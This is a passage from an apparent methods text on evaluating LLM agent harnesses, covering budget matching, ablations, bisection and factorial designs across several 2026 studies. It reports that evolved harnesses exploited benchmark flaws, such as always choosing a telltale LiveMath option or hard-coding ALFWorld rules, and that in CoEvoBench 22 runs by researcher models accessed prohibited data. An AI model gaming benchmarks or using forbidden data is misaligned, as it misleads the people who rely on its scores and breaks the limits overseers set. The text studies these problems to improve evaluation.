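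Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 settings, covering three evolution programs, 11 models and four benchmarks. The gain was significant in 21 of them. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and test-time scaling for 14%, which leaves 32% as residual. Overfitting and scaling together made up more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21. Averaging their rows by benchmark shows how much these figures depend on the tasks:

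| Benchmark | Settings with a significant gain | Overfitting | Scaling | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research mathematics, has a flaw that explains most of the results in its row. Of the 35 search questions, 21 included the option that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven, and this was always the right answer. All three evolution programs found the pattern. On ALFWorld, the evolved harnesses for the two smallest models contained fixed rules for the household tasks and never called the model. CREATE rewards long lists of varied answers, so making more calls directly raises the score, and the harness with 20 calls per task was evolved on that benchmark. With a different mix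 of benchmarks, the overall 54% could easily have been 20% or 80%.

New test tasks would not have exposed these shortcuts. The ALFWorld harness for the smallest model solved 93.3% of unseen games, because the same rules apply throughout the simulator. A smaller LiveMath harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained the telltale option, but only 22 of the 71 without it.

The method can only disable shortcuts that someone has detected and that can be removed without breaking anything else. Ding and colleagues therefore treat O as a lower bound on overfitting and G as an upper bound on real improvement. This caution is justified, because in two of the SWE-bench settings the method assigned the whole gain to the residual, yet the evolved harness did worse than the original on new tasks.

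The split between scaling and design depends on which is changed first, as with the joint changes discussed earlier. Harness-Delta Attribution measures the value of extra compute with the original harness, so in the invented table above it would credit scaling with 46 − 40 = 6 points and the design with the remaining 10. Changing the design first would credit the design with 2 points and scaling with 14. Checking whether the order matters in a real case would require running the neutralized harness at the original budget, which is not part of the procedure. T, O and G add up to the total whichever order is used, because G is defined as the remainder, so their sum can't show whether the order matters.

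Ding and colleagues cap each published share between 0% and 100%, which hides negative residuals. For Qwen3.6-35B on CREATE, the original harness with more compute beat the evolved one, so the raw residual was negative, but the gain is reported as 100% scaling and 0% residual. They test only the total gain for significance. In the Qwen3-4B case, three tasks that all changed in the same direction would give an exact p-value of 0.25, so the overfitting share could be due to chance.

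Matching the inference budget requires judgment even when a human approves the match. On CREATE, another evolution program raised the average from 1.04 to 2.46 calls per task, and the matched baseline got three, 22% more than the evolved harness used. The extra calls push up the share of the gain attributed to scaling, which was 75%. Counting a task as solved when any of three attempts passes also favors the baseline, because a deployed agent has no grader to identify which attempt to submit. Both choices are defensible, but a stricter reviewer would have attributed less of the gain to scaling and more to the residual.

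### Memory and skill modules for web agents

Web agents often have modules that learn from earlier tasks. AWM records successful workflows, ASI turns them into reusable Python functions, and ReasoningBank stores lessons from successes and failures. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that have these modules with a plain agent that uses its tokens to act instead. The agents with modules could take up to 10 steps per task, and the plain agent up to 15. The plain agent also removed duplicated text from web pages to shorten its input.

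The comparison covered 655 tasks in WebArena, a set of realistic copies of websites, with three runs of each configuration. The table gives the success rate, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets.

| Model | Plain agent, 15 steps | AWM | ASI | ReasoningBank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% (73.6) | 39.3% (99.3) | 41.0% (107.3) | 39.3% (82.6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% (90.2) | 27.0% (88.5) | 29.0% (99.8) | 24.6% (81.0) |
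| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% (95.5) | 38.0% (115.0) | 40.2% (125.8) | 37.0% (101.9) |

The plain agent had the highest average success rate with every model. Hajimiri and colleagues point out that step limits match budgets only roughly. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent used more tokens than two of the three modules, but with the other two models it used the fewest.

Testing the changes separately makes the modules look even worse with Gemini. In the average weighted by number of tasks, a plain agent with 10 steps and no page trimming solved 41.4%, slightly more than any of the agents with modules, and used about 73,000 tokens. So on average the modules gave no gain that matching budgets could have removed. They did help in places. On the site-administration tasks, ASI solved 52.8% against 48.7% for the 10-step agent, but a plain agent with 15 steps solved 57.1% and still used fewer tokens than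 ASI.

Nearly all of these tokens are input, so caching could change the comparison. With Gemini, the plain agent used fewer output tokens than every module on all four websites. The choice between counting total tokens and counting only output tokens affects ReasoningBank most. On the GitLab tasks, it used 7% fewer total tokens than the plain agent but about three times as many output tokens.

On WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, the plain agent and ReasoningBank tied at 55.6%. Hajimiri and colleagues note that their tasks rarely require remembering earlier ones, and that a library of skills built once before deployment would spread the tokens used to build it over many uses. Memory could well justify the tokens it uses when tasks depend on earlier ones or when such a library is reused often.

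### One agent or several

A multi-agent system divides a task between several model calls with different roles, which usually multiplies the number of tokens used. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts, without tools. All six had the same total limit on reasoning tokens, and the multi-agent designs split it between their agents. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two question sets for the single agent and three of the multi-agent designs. In the sequential design, each worker solves one step; in the debate, two agents criticize each other's answers; and in the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

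| Requested reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A test run only at a limit of 1,000 tokens would show the single agent beating the ensemble by 8.5 points, but at 10,000 tokens the lead is 0.6 points. However, the two setups used different numbers of tokens under the same limit. At the highest limit, on one of the question sets, DeepSeek-R1-70B scored 45.6% as a single agent using 960 reasoning tokens and 45.8% as an ensemble using 3,163. The ensemble caught up by using more of the token limit, most of which the single agent left unused.

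The multi-agent lead at 100 tokens is doubtful for a similar reason. Much of it comes from the Gemini models, which exceeded the limit. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same question set, the sequential design scored 46.2% and the single agent 33.3%. The service reported 73 reasoning tokens for the sequential design and 89 for the single agent, but their visible reasoning came to about 753 and 197 tokens, so the sequential design used almost four times as many.

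Tran and Kiela also argue from theory that the messages agents pass on cannot contain more information about the answer than the original context they are made from. An ideal reader would therefore do at least as well with the full context as with the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, so a multi-agent design could still do better when a single agent handles its context badly. In their test, this happened only when they severely damaged the context. With 70% of it masked, the sequential design scored 23.1% and the single agent 22.0%, but with 30% masked the single agent was ahead.

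Yang and Shi studied customer-service agents on a successor to tau-bench with airline, retail and telecom tasks. Their multi-agent system had an orchestrator that planned and spoke to the customer, a second agent that used the database, and a third that advised on policy. The three agents shared one output-token limit per conversation. Yang and Shi set it by running the single agent without a limit and multiplying the 75th percentile of its output-token use by four. The resulting limit would not have constrained any of the single agent's calibration runs.

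The multi-agent system did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed basic checks, and tied in the other. Over all 13, it succeeded in 39% of conversations and the single agent in 70%. Conversations in which the multi-agent system ran out of tokens accounted for 74% of the average drop in success rate.

That share does not measure how much the system would recover without the cap, because some of those conversations would have failed anyway. Yang and Shi removed the cap in three combinations. In one, the multi-agent system went from 22.0 points behind the single agent to 0.7 points ahead, using 5.5 times as many tokens. In another, it stayed 10.0 points behind, and in the third, the two systems remained tied. They did not remove the cap in the combination with the largest loss, 80.7 points, where 68% of the conversations had run out of tokens.

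The system also had a design fault. The orchestrator had no access to the definitions of the database tools, and only about a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. A corrected version raised this to 13 of 18 orders in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with it. Their result is strong evidence against this system but weaker evidence against multi-agent systems for customer service in general.

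In these studies, a plain agent is much harder to beat when it has the same budget as the system it is compared with than when it has a smaller one. The results differ when budgets are large. In Tran and Kiela's tests, most multi-agent designs matched the plain agent at high limits, while Yang and Shi's system still did worse in one of the three combinations where its budget wasn't a constraint. Ding and colleagues found that the evolved harnesses on SWE-bench kept most of their gain after compute matching, at least on the search tasks. The experiments differ in their tasks, the quality of the designs and what they counted toward the budget (reasoning tokens, all output tokens, or mostly calls), so it isn't possible to say which of these explains the different results.

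An earlier rule of thumb, that extra agents help when a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of the tasks, doesn't settle the question either. Yang and Shi set out to test the rule, and the multi-agent system lost in both of their combinations that were clearly below that level. Tran and Kiela's single agent also averaged below 45% at every token limit, yet it had the highest average from 500 tokens upward.

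### Caps that favor one configuration

A cap that is the same for every configuration can still favor some over others, because it affects only those that reach it. Li and colleagues had agents build simulation models of power converters, and their harness stopped a run once the language model had produced a set number of output tokens. With a cap of 115,000 tokens, their main local model succeeded in 1 of 48 runs, and in 26 of the 48 the submitted file was still identical to the empty template. With a cap of 230,000, the same model succeeded in 32 of 62 runs.

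A cloud model, gpt-6.1-sol, succeeded in all 12 of its runs at the lower cap of 115,000 tokens and never used more than 49% of it. The two models therefore appear to be almost 100 percentage points apart at that cap, although the local model solves about half of the runs at 230,000 tokens. The cloud model is clearly better at these tasks, but the lower cap roughly doubles the apparent gap.

The agents' instructions also stated a budget, so the improvement could have come from the stated budget rather than the enforced limit. Li and colleagues checked this by enforcing a limit of 230,000 while leaving the stated budget at 115,000. All four runs succeeded, compared with one of eight on the same two tasks when both numbers were 115,000 (p = 0.013). Raising the enforced limit was therefore enough to change the success rate. They did not test a higher stated budget with the lower limit enforced,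 so the stated budget may also have some effect.

In another test, the harness added the number of tokens used and remaining to every tool result. The share of runs that hit the cap fell from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16, but the success rate did not change significantly (14 of 24 without the counts and 12 of 16 with them). An evaluator who compares two harnesses under a cap should check whether both give the model its remaining token count.

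A tight cap can even waste money. If a run succeeds with probability p, and E_pass and E_fail are the average costs of a successful and a failed run, the expected cost of one solved task is

E_pass + ((1 − p)/p) · E_fail

With one success in 48 runs, the output tokens counted per solved task include those from the 47 failures. The local model used 5.4 million output tokens per solved task at the lower cap and 0.40 million at the higher one.

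Because of such thresholds, comparing configurations at several budgets is safer than comparing them at one. In the combination where Yang and Shi's multi-agent system caught up with the single agent, it was 27.3 points behind with an allowance equal to the 75th percentile of the single agent's usage, 22.0 points behind with four times that, and level without a cap. Each result would be a fair budget-matched or total comparison, but would give a different impression of the system. Similarly, AWM beat the plain web agent on Reddit tasks when both had 10 steps. Hajimiri and colleagues then raised the plain agent's limit in stages, and at 25 steps it had overtaken AWM while still using fewer tokens.

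To draw such a curve, the evaluator chooses the caps in advance, runs both configurations at each one, and plots the score against the amount of inference each one actually used. Each cap needs its own run because an agent that knows its limit may stop exploring earlier and submit what it has, so cutting a longer run short can give a different result. Liu, Guo and colleagues summarize their curves by the area underneath divided by the budget, which gives higher scores to methods that reach good results early. But two curves that cross can have the same area, and someone with a fixed budget needs to know where they cross.

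## Ablations that add or remove one change

Matching budgets separates the effect of a larger budget from the effect of a new design, but the design may still combine a new prompt, workflow and tool set. An ablation isolates one of these changes by comparing two agents that differ only in that change. The evaluator can add the change to the old agent or remove it from the new one.

For a new tool set t′, the add-one effect is

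Y(m, p, w, t′) − Y(m, p, w, t)

and the remove-one effect, written so that a helpful change comes out positive, is

Y(m′, p′, w′, t′) − Y(m′, p′, w′, t)

The add-one effect is the main effect of the tools. The remove-one effect is that main effect plus every interaction that involves the tools, because all the other changes are already in place. With four changed components, there are seven such interactions, made up of three pairs, three triples and one four-way term. The add-one and remove-one effects are equal if all seven are zero or, less plausibly, if they cancel out. With two changed components, the gap between the two effects equals the single interaction, which was 13 points in the invented example with a new model and a new prompt.

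Neither set of effects has to add up to the total gain. The sum of the add-one effects leaves out every interaction, while the sum of the remove-one effects includes each two-way interaction twice and each three-way interaction three times.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a harness for a 9-billion-parameter model that included a ledger and a file of lessons. Adding the ledger alone left the score within noise of the bare model. Adding both raised it by 0.076 on the development tasks and 0.092 on held-out tasks. Removing the ledger from the finished harness, along with the controls that depend on it, lowered the score by 0.088 on the development tasks and 0.145 on held-out tasks, the largest loss of any removal. An evaluator who tested only additions would therefore have discarded the component that ranked first in the removal tests.

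### What to put in place of the removed part

Removing a change should mean restoring the component's old version rather than deleting it, because an agent without a prompt or control loop was not one of the versions being compared.

| Component | What to restore | What a crude removal can break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | the old weights, with their own message format | the new parser rejects the old model's tool calls |
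| Prompt | the old text | the model has no instructions for the new tools |
| Workflow | the old control loop | a later step waits for output that no step produces |
| Tools | the old tool, or a plain substitute | the prompt still recommends a tool that is gone, and each attempt to call it wastes a turn |

Removing a component outright can exaggerate its value. For example, if the question is whether a coding agent's new file editor is better than the old one, deleting the agent's only editor instead measures the value of being able to edit files at all.

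A substitute component can itself lower the score, though. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) tested a harness that records past experience in a memory and a graph of task states. Its average score fell from 83.1 to 77.3 with the memory disabled and to 79.5 with the graph disabled. When the developers kept both but replaced the specialized procedure for updating them with a generic one, the score fell further, to 73.4. Badly kept records may have been worse than no memory, so the 9.7-point loss doesn't measure what the specialized procedure adds to an agent without records.

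Adding a planning instruction changes a prompt's content but also makes it longer. A placebo text can help separate these effects, and *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* used a sham planning text for this purpose. With the model doubao-pro, the real text beat a minimal version by 8 of 69 tasks, and the sham text beat the minimal version by 5. Neither difference was significant, but an evaluator who compared the real text only with the minimal version would have attributed all eight tasks to the plan.

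It also helps to check that removing a component had the intended effect. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) removed parts of a harness for simulated science experiments and counted the errors that each part was supposed to prevent. Removing the checks on proposed actions, while keeping the basic parsing of actions, raised the number of tasks with the targeted error from 0 to 30 out of 241. Removing the memory raised the number of tasks with repeated, uninformative observations from 14 to 48. These counts are better evidence that the parts prevent those errors than a lower score would be, although the full system ran in a separate batch and each reduced version ran only once.

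Developers usually tune the rest of an agent around the part that an ablation removes. *Harness^2* (2026) removed the skills from an automatically improved harness, and the average score fell from 80.8 to 75.5. Rerunning the improvement process without skills might have recovered some of those 5.3 points, but the paper did not test this. The result therefore shows how much the finished agent loses without its skills, but not how well an agent built without them could score.

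### One package under three context windows

An ablation also keeps the testing conditions fixed, so its result may hold only under those conditions. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two settings of one coding harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The control kept the full conversation and stopped when the conversation no longer fit in the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The treatment began shortening older tool results when the window was half full, always leaving the newest four intact. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and each attempt had a limit of 480 seconds.

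| Context window | Solved by control | Solved by treatment | Only treatment / only control | McNemar p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | 34 / 5 | < 0.0001 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 | 20 / 9 | 0.061 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 | 9 / 10 | 1 |

The effect was 17.2 points with the smallest window and −0.6 with the largest, which makes sense because fewer than 1% of runs filled the largest window. Lewis tested the windows one after another, so other changes between the campaigns may have contributed to the pattern. Each task had only one run per setting, but a split of 34 to 5 is too uneven to be chance.

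The cause of the 29-task gain is less clear. The treatment also included a detector that prompted the model to change approach when it repeated a failing command, and safeguards against a few predictable command errors. Lewis therefore attributes the gain to the whole package and proposes testing the detector separately. The treatment also processed 80.7 million prompt tokens, compared with the control's 37.8 million, largely because it kept working after the control had run out of context space. The gain is therefore a total effect, as defined in the previous section, rather than a budget-matched one. Because SWE-agent and Codex both shorten their histories, the gain over an ordinary harness would probably be smaller than over this control.

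The same package, tasks and small window gave different gains with other models: 31 tasks with Devstral, 22 with Qwen3.8 and 9 with Nemotron.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the window or the model. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, removing a check on when a 4-billion-parameter agent may finish did not lower the score on the development tasks. On held-out tasks, it lowered the score by 0.077, and the share of runs that delivered a result fell from 88% to 73%. *Asclepius* (2026), a study of clinical agents, added three components one at a time. The self-evolving harness gave the largest gain over all ten batches of cases, but on the held-out batches it added 0.04 to a baseline of 3.78, while subagents that could act on their own added 0.19.

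### Translating one document at a time

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, ran add-one ablations with an agent on the retail tasks of tau-bench. The agent reads a store policy, tool descriptions, and the tools' error messages. Each time, Chen translated only one of these three kinds of text from English into Chinese and ran the agent 1,080 times. The main outcome was how often a run stalled, defined as at least five replies in a row with no tool call and no more than two tokens each.

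| Translated into Chinese | Stalled runs | Change in success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9.8% | |
| Policy | 2.6% | +5.1 points |
| Tool descriptions | 0.6% | +9.6 points |
| Error messages | 4.5% | +5.2 points |
| All of them | 1.8% | +5.6 points |

The changes in success add up to 19.9 points, but translating everything raised success by only 5.6 points. The reductions in stalling add up to 21.7 points, but only 9.8% of the original runs stalled, so these reductions could not have been additive.

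The dates of the runs weaken this evidence. Chen ran the versions with one translated document each in a single batch, but reused results for the English baseline and the fully translated version from at least a day earlier. The provider offers no fixed model versions, so the model could have changed in between. A change that raised every score in the later batch by 4.8 points would have inflated the sum of the separate gains by 14.4 points, enough to explain the whole discrepancy. There is no evidence of such a large shift, but the design can't rule it out. Alternating all five versions within one batch would have avoided the problem.

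Comparisons within the later batch are safer. Chen predicted that the error messages would matter most for stalling, but translating them had the smallest effect. Chen still treats the order of the documents as an observation, partly because the study did not correct for multiple comparisons and had little power to detect small differences.

The Chinese policy was also shorter, with 36% as many characters as the English one. To test whether length explained the effect, Chen padded the fully translated version to the English length. Success changed by 0.2 points, so length probably matters little, though Chen did not pad each document separately.

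### Useful edits that do not add up

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a program to revise a minimal harness, which had a single command-line tool, over ten rounds. GPT-5.4's score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. They then added each part of the final harness to the original one separately. The table shows the changes from the original score in percentage points. Middleware here means workflow code, chiefly a forced check before the agent finishes.

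| Added part | All 89 tasks | 4 easy | 55 medium | 30 hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | +5.6 | −37.5 | +5.4 | +11.6 |
| Tools | +3.3 | −12.5 | +9.1 | −5.0 |
| Middleware | +2.2 | +12.5 | +3.6 | −1.7 |
| System prompt | −2.3 | −12.5 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| Sum of the rows above | +8.8 | −50.0 | +18.1 | −0.1 |
| Full harness | +7.3 | +12.5 | +10.0 | +1.6 |

Lin and colleagues point out that the separate gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, while the full harness gained only 7.3. They suggest that the memory, middleware and prompt all make the agent verify its work, and that combining them therefore wastes turns on repeated checks.

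But the full harness also includes the new prompt, which lowered the score by 2.3 points on its own. Including it brings the sum of the separate effects to 8.8 points, which is 1.5 points above the actual gain, or little more than one task. On the hard tasks, where memory alone beat the full harness by 10 points, the losses from the other parts are enough to explain the difference without any interaction. The overlap explanation fits the medium tasks better, since the separate gains add up to 18.1 points but the full harness gained 10.0.

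Chance could explain much of this. Memory had the largest overall effect, but the difference was only about five tasks, and McNemar's exact test needs at least six to reach significance at the 5% level. Zeng and colleagues also found that the same agent's scores on Terminal-Bench can have a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points across repeated tests.

The new prompt's −2.3 is also hard to interpret because, as Lin and colleagues explain, its 79 lines of instructions depend on the other new parts. Adding it to the old harness resembles a crude removal, since it gives the model advice that the model can't fully follow. Restoring the old prompt in the finished harness would show whether the new one helps there.

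A written reason for each edit cannot replace an ablation. The revising program had to predict which tasks its edits would fix and which they might break. Its predicted fixes came true 33.7% of the time and its predicted failures 11.8% of the time, compared with 6.5% and 5.6% for random guesses.

### Thirty-five releases with one model

Ben Sghaier and colleagues held the model fixed and changed the whole harness. They ran 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code with the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B on their own server, using 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and two runs per task. The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with no significant trend over time (rank correlation 0.21, p = 0.23). Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest releases.

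This is good evidence that the later releases cost more with this model, but much weaker evidence about which releases were better. The two runs of a release disagreed on 12.3% of the tasks, which Ben Sghaier and colleagues consider consistent enough to rule out chance as the cause of the fluctuations. However, at that rate, chance alone gives a release's average score a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The scores of 35 equally good releases would then typically span about 10 points, compared with the 16 observed. Some releases probably did differ in quality, but chance alone would produce a change of 7 points or more in one or two of the 34 steps between neighboring releases.

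Moving from one release to the next also changes several things at once. Version 0.1.5, for example, rewrote the search tools and restructured how tool output returns to the model. Version 0.5.1 changed the default sampling settings, and the study used the defaults, so the model's settings varied too. The experiment therefore separates the effect of the harness from that of the model's weights, but not the effects of the prompt, tools and workflow from one another. It also covers only one model, and a newer one might have made better use of the later releases.

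### Searching a sequence of versions by halving

When a score has dropped somewhere in a long series of versions, testing all of them is expensive. Programmers use bisection instead, which *BISCEPTER* (2026) describes for ordinary software:

1. Take an earlier version that works and a later one that fails.
2. Test the version halfway between them.
3. If it works, continue with the later half. If it fails, continue with the earlier half.
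4. Stop when a working version and a failing one are next to each other.

The change between the last version that passes and the first that fails introduced the failure. With binary search, eight tests are enough to find it among the roughly 160 releases that Codex might publish in three months. *BISCEPTER* reduces the number further by choosing each test according to how likely each change is to contain the fault.

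Agent evaluations are noisier than software tests. If each verdict is correct 90% of the time, all eight will be correct only 43% of the time, and a wrong verdict sends the search into the wrong half. Each step therefore needs enough runs to distinguish the drop from noise. The method also depends on the failure persisting once it appears, but scores may rise and fall across successive releases.

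Bisection can also mislead when a regression depends on two changes. Suppose version 40 renames a tool's option, which does no harm because the prompt includes an example of the new name, and version 120 deletes the example to save space. Bisection correctly finds that the failures start at version 120, but the prompt change is not the only cause, because restoring the old option name would also fix them. *SWE-Hub* (2026), a system that produces practice tasks for coding agents, deliberately creates such regressions by combining edits that are each reasonable alone.

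The search can fail completely when the model, prompt and tools each have their own version history. An evaluator who starts from the old agent and moves through one history at a time never tests the harmful combination. Starting from the new agent and rolling back one component at a time does reveal the problem, and the pattern of results helps to identify its cause:

| Test | Failure needs both changes | Either change causes failure |
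| --- | --- | --- |
| Add each change alone to the old agent | works both times | fails both times |
| Remove each change alone from the new agent | works both times | fails both times |

tianpan.co's *Multi-Axis Agent Bisection* describes an engineer who rolls back the model, the prompt and the search index one at a time, and sees the tests fail every time. The post attributes the failure to the new model misreading a new tool description. That explanation doesn't fit, because if the failure needed both changes, rolling back the model would have fixed it. Failure after every single rollback suggests several separate causes, or one outside the parts rolled back. The post's advice to change at most two components between evaluations is still useful, because four configurations then cover every combination.

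### When one ablation is enough

A single ablation is enough to decide whether to make one change to one agent. A team deciding whether to add a tool to its current agent needs only the add-one effect, because interactions with changes it doesn't plan to make don't affect the decision. To decide whether to drop a tool from the finished agent, it needs the remove-one effect. In both cases, the tasks, context window and budget should match those in actual use, and the team should run the two versions side by side, with enough reruns to measure the noise.

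The same result is misleading when used to rank components or divide up a gain. If two tools do the same job, removing either one can have almost no effect because the other takes over, but removing both may reduce performance a lot. Parts that work only together, like the ledger and the lessons, can look worthless when added alone.

A shared baseline can also make several ablations wrong in the same direction. If the old agent happens to score low, every added change looks useful. With four changes to compare against one baseline, running the baseline about twice as often as each variant makes the best use of a fixed number of runs.

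Testing both additions and removals reveals many of these problems. With two or three changed components, the two kinds of test together cover every configuration. With four, they cover 10 of the 16, missing the six agents with exactly two new components. If a component's add-one and remove-one effects differ by more than the noise, some of its interactions matter, but the evaluator can't tell which without running more of those six.

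## Experiments that cross whole families of changes

When four components change, adding and removing single changes leaves six of the 16 configurations untested. An evaluator who wants to test every combination has to keep the number of switches small, because 20 edits that can each be on or off give more than a million configurations. One compromise is to group the edits into four change families, one each for the model, prompt, workflow and tools, and switch each family on or off as a unit.

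### Sixteen configurations, or eight

Statisticians call an experiment that runs combinations of switches a factorial design. With four families, the full design runs all 16 configurations on the same tasks. The average effect of the new model is the mean score of the eight configurations that use it minus the mean score of the eight that don't. The evaluator estimates the interaction of model and prompt by applying the earlier four-score formula under each of the four combinations of workflow and tools and averaging the results.

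Every run contributes to every estimate, so this design needs fewer runs than separate ablations. If one score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between reruns, running each configuration once gives a standard deviation of 0.75 points for each average effect and 1.5 points for each pair interaction. Separate ablations would take 40 runs to measure all four components as precisely, with eight for each variant and eight for a shared baseline. However, an average effect may not match the effect in any agent that people use. In the earlier invented example, the new model added 4.5 points on average, but its effect under each prompt was different from that average.

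Half of the design may be enough. One half consists of the eight configurations with an even number of new components: the old agent, the new agent, and the six with exactly two changes. The other half consists of the four configurations that add one change to the old agent and the four that remove one change from the new agent. A team that has already run the old agent, the new agent, and all eight of these ablations needs only the six two-change configurations to complete the full design.

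The even half can't separate every effect. In it, the model and prompt match (both old or both new) exactly when the workflow and tools match. If matching agents score higher, the data can't show which pair is responsible. The same reasoning gives the full list of effects that the eight runs mix together:

| Estimate | Mixed with |
| --- | --- |
| Average effect of the model | prompt–workflow–tools interaction |
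| Average effect of the prompt | model–workflow–tools interaction |
| Average effect of the workflow | model–prompt–tools interaction |
| Average effect of the tools | model–prompt–workflow interaction |
| Model–prompt interaction | workflow–tools interaction |
| Model–workflow interaction | prompt–tools interaction |
| Model–tools interaction | prompt–workflow interaction |

The four-way interaction can't be separated from the overall average. Suppose a new control loop works well only with a new tool, creating a workflow–tools interaction of 8 points, and nothing else interacts. The estimated model–prompt interaction will also be 8 points. An evaluator who knows how the loop works might guess the right explanation, but only runs from the other half of the combinations can confirm it.

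The average effects are reliable if the three-way interactions are small. That is often a reasonable assumption, but it did not hold for the search agents that Chandradevan and colleagues studied.

### What a family switch hides

A family's effect is the joint effect of all its edits, so it does not show how much each edit contributed. If one prompt edit adds 4 points and another removes 4, the prompt family appears to have no effect, and a developer who discards the whole family loses a useful edit. A small family effect is therefore weak evidence about the individual edits, and any edit that matters for a decision needs its own ablation.

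Some edits belong to two families. If a new tool comes with a paragraph in the prompt on when to use it, the evaluator should add or remove both together and decide in advance whether they count as a tool change or a prompt change.

### CoEvoBench

*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do an agent developer's job of improving both weights and harness. Each "researcher" model started with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, in a minimal harness. The researcher had 24 hours, four graphics processors and $100 to spend on a stronger teacher model to generate training data. It could study some tasks in detail, received only scores on a second group, and never saw the test tasks. Five researchers each made three attempts at each of five task sets, for 75 runs in all. The task sets covered software repair, terminal work, AppWorld,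 telecom customer service, and tool use with memory.

The starting agent had a weighted average of 1.1% on the test tasks. GPT-6 Astra raised it to 31.2% and Claude Opus 5 to 24.2%, while the other three researchers reached between 7.9% and 12.2%. The instruction-tuned version of the same small model scored 37.4% in an established reference harness. An audit found that 22 runs had accessed prohibited data, so Xiao and colleagues analyzed the causes of the gains in the other 53.

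They split the gain into two steps, averaging over those 53 systems:

| Weights | Harness | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | initial | 1.2% |
| Original | researcher's | 16.9% |
| Submitted | researcher's | 21.8% |

This split attributes 15.7 points to the harness and 4.9 to training. But it includes no score for the trained weights in the initial harness, so it covers only one of the two orders in which the changes could be added and can't measure the interaction between them. If the trained weights scored 2% in the initial harness (an invented figure), adding training first would attribute 0.8 points to training and 19.8 to the harness.

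The 4.9-point average also includes 18 systems whose researchers submitted the original weights, so training contributed nothing to them. Among the 35 systems with trained weights, the average effect of training in the finished harness works out to about 7.4 points.

Even a complete table would depend on how the researcher developed the system as much as on the value of training. In one software-repair run, GLM-5.3 built an interface to match publicly available training examples. With that interface, the trained model solved 44 of 200 selection tasks and the original model solved none, so the split assigns the whole gain to training. Astra instead rewrote the interface to suit the original weights and scored between 19.8% and 28.9% on the test tasks without submitting any trained weights.

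### A worked interaction

For the 35 systems with trained weights, Xiao and colleagues also ran a complete two-by-two comparison, testing the trained and instruction-tuned weights in both the researcher's harness and the reference harness.

| Weights | Researcher's harness | Reference harness | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-tuned | 30.2% | 37.8% | +7.6 |
| Trained by the researcher | 19.8% | 2.6% | −17.2 |

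The interaction is −17.2 − 7.6 = −24.8 points. This is much too large to be rerun noise, since repeated tests of a finished system had standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.4 points on the three task sets where Xiao and colleagues measured them. Converting percentages to another scale, such as log-odds, can remove some interactions, but not this one, because one model's score would still rise and the other's would still fall.

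The interaction varies widely by task set, from −73.7 points for telecom service to −5.8 for AppWorld. It is −30.2 for tool use with memory, −24.6 for terminal work and −23.9 for software repair. On AppWorld, both sets of weights scored higher in the researchers' harnesses than in the reference harness, so most of the trained weights' loss in the reference harness is not due to a special fit between weights and harness.

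Xiao and colleagues attribute the interaction to the training data. They argue that the model learned from runs recorded in one harness and so picked up habits that suit that harness. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include the original weights in the reference harness, which would be a useful control. If those also scored close to zero, the trained weights' 2.6% might only show that a model without general instruction tuning can't follow the reference harness's format. The interaction would still be real, but training would not have caused it.

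A single AppWorld run by Astra offers a closer look. The table shows how many of the same 51 selection tasks each combination solved.

| Harness | Original weights | First training | Second training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version | 30 | 35 | |
| Revised version | 38 | 34 | 42 |

The first training raised the score by 5 tasks in the earlier harness and lowered it by 4 in the revised one, an interaction of −9 tasks. Each task count comes from a single evaluation. If these counts had a standard deviation of two tasks, the interaction would have a standard deviation of four, so −9 would be suggestive but not conclusive, especially since the researchers picked this run as an illustration.

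The second training restored a gain of four tasks, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to retraining on data from the revised harness. However, Astra had also doubled the usable data, from 91 to 183 records, and the maximum length of a training example, so the recovery has at least three possible causes. The final agent solved only 22 of 51 test tasks, which also shows how much repeated selection can inflate a development score.

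### Small averages that conceal large effects

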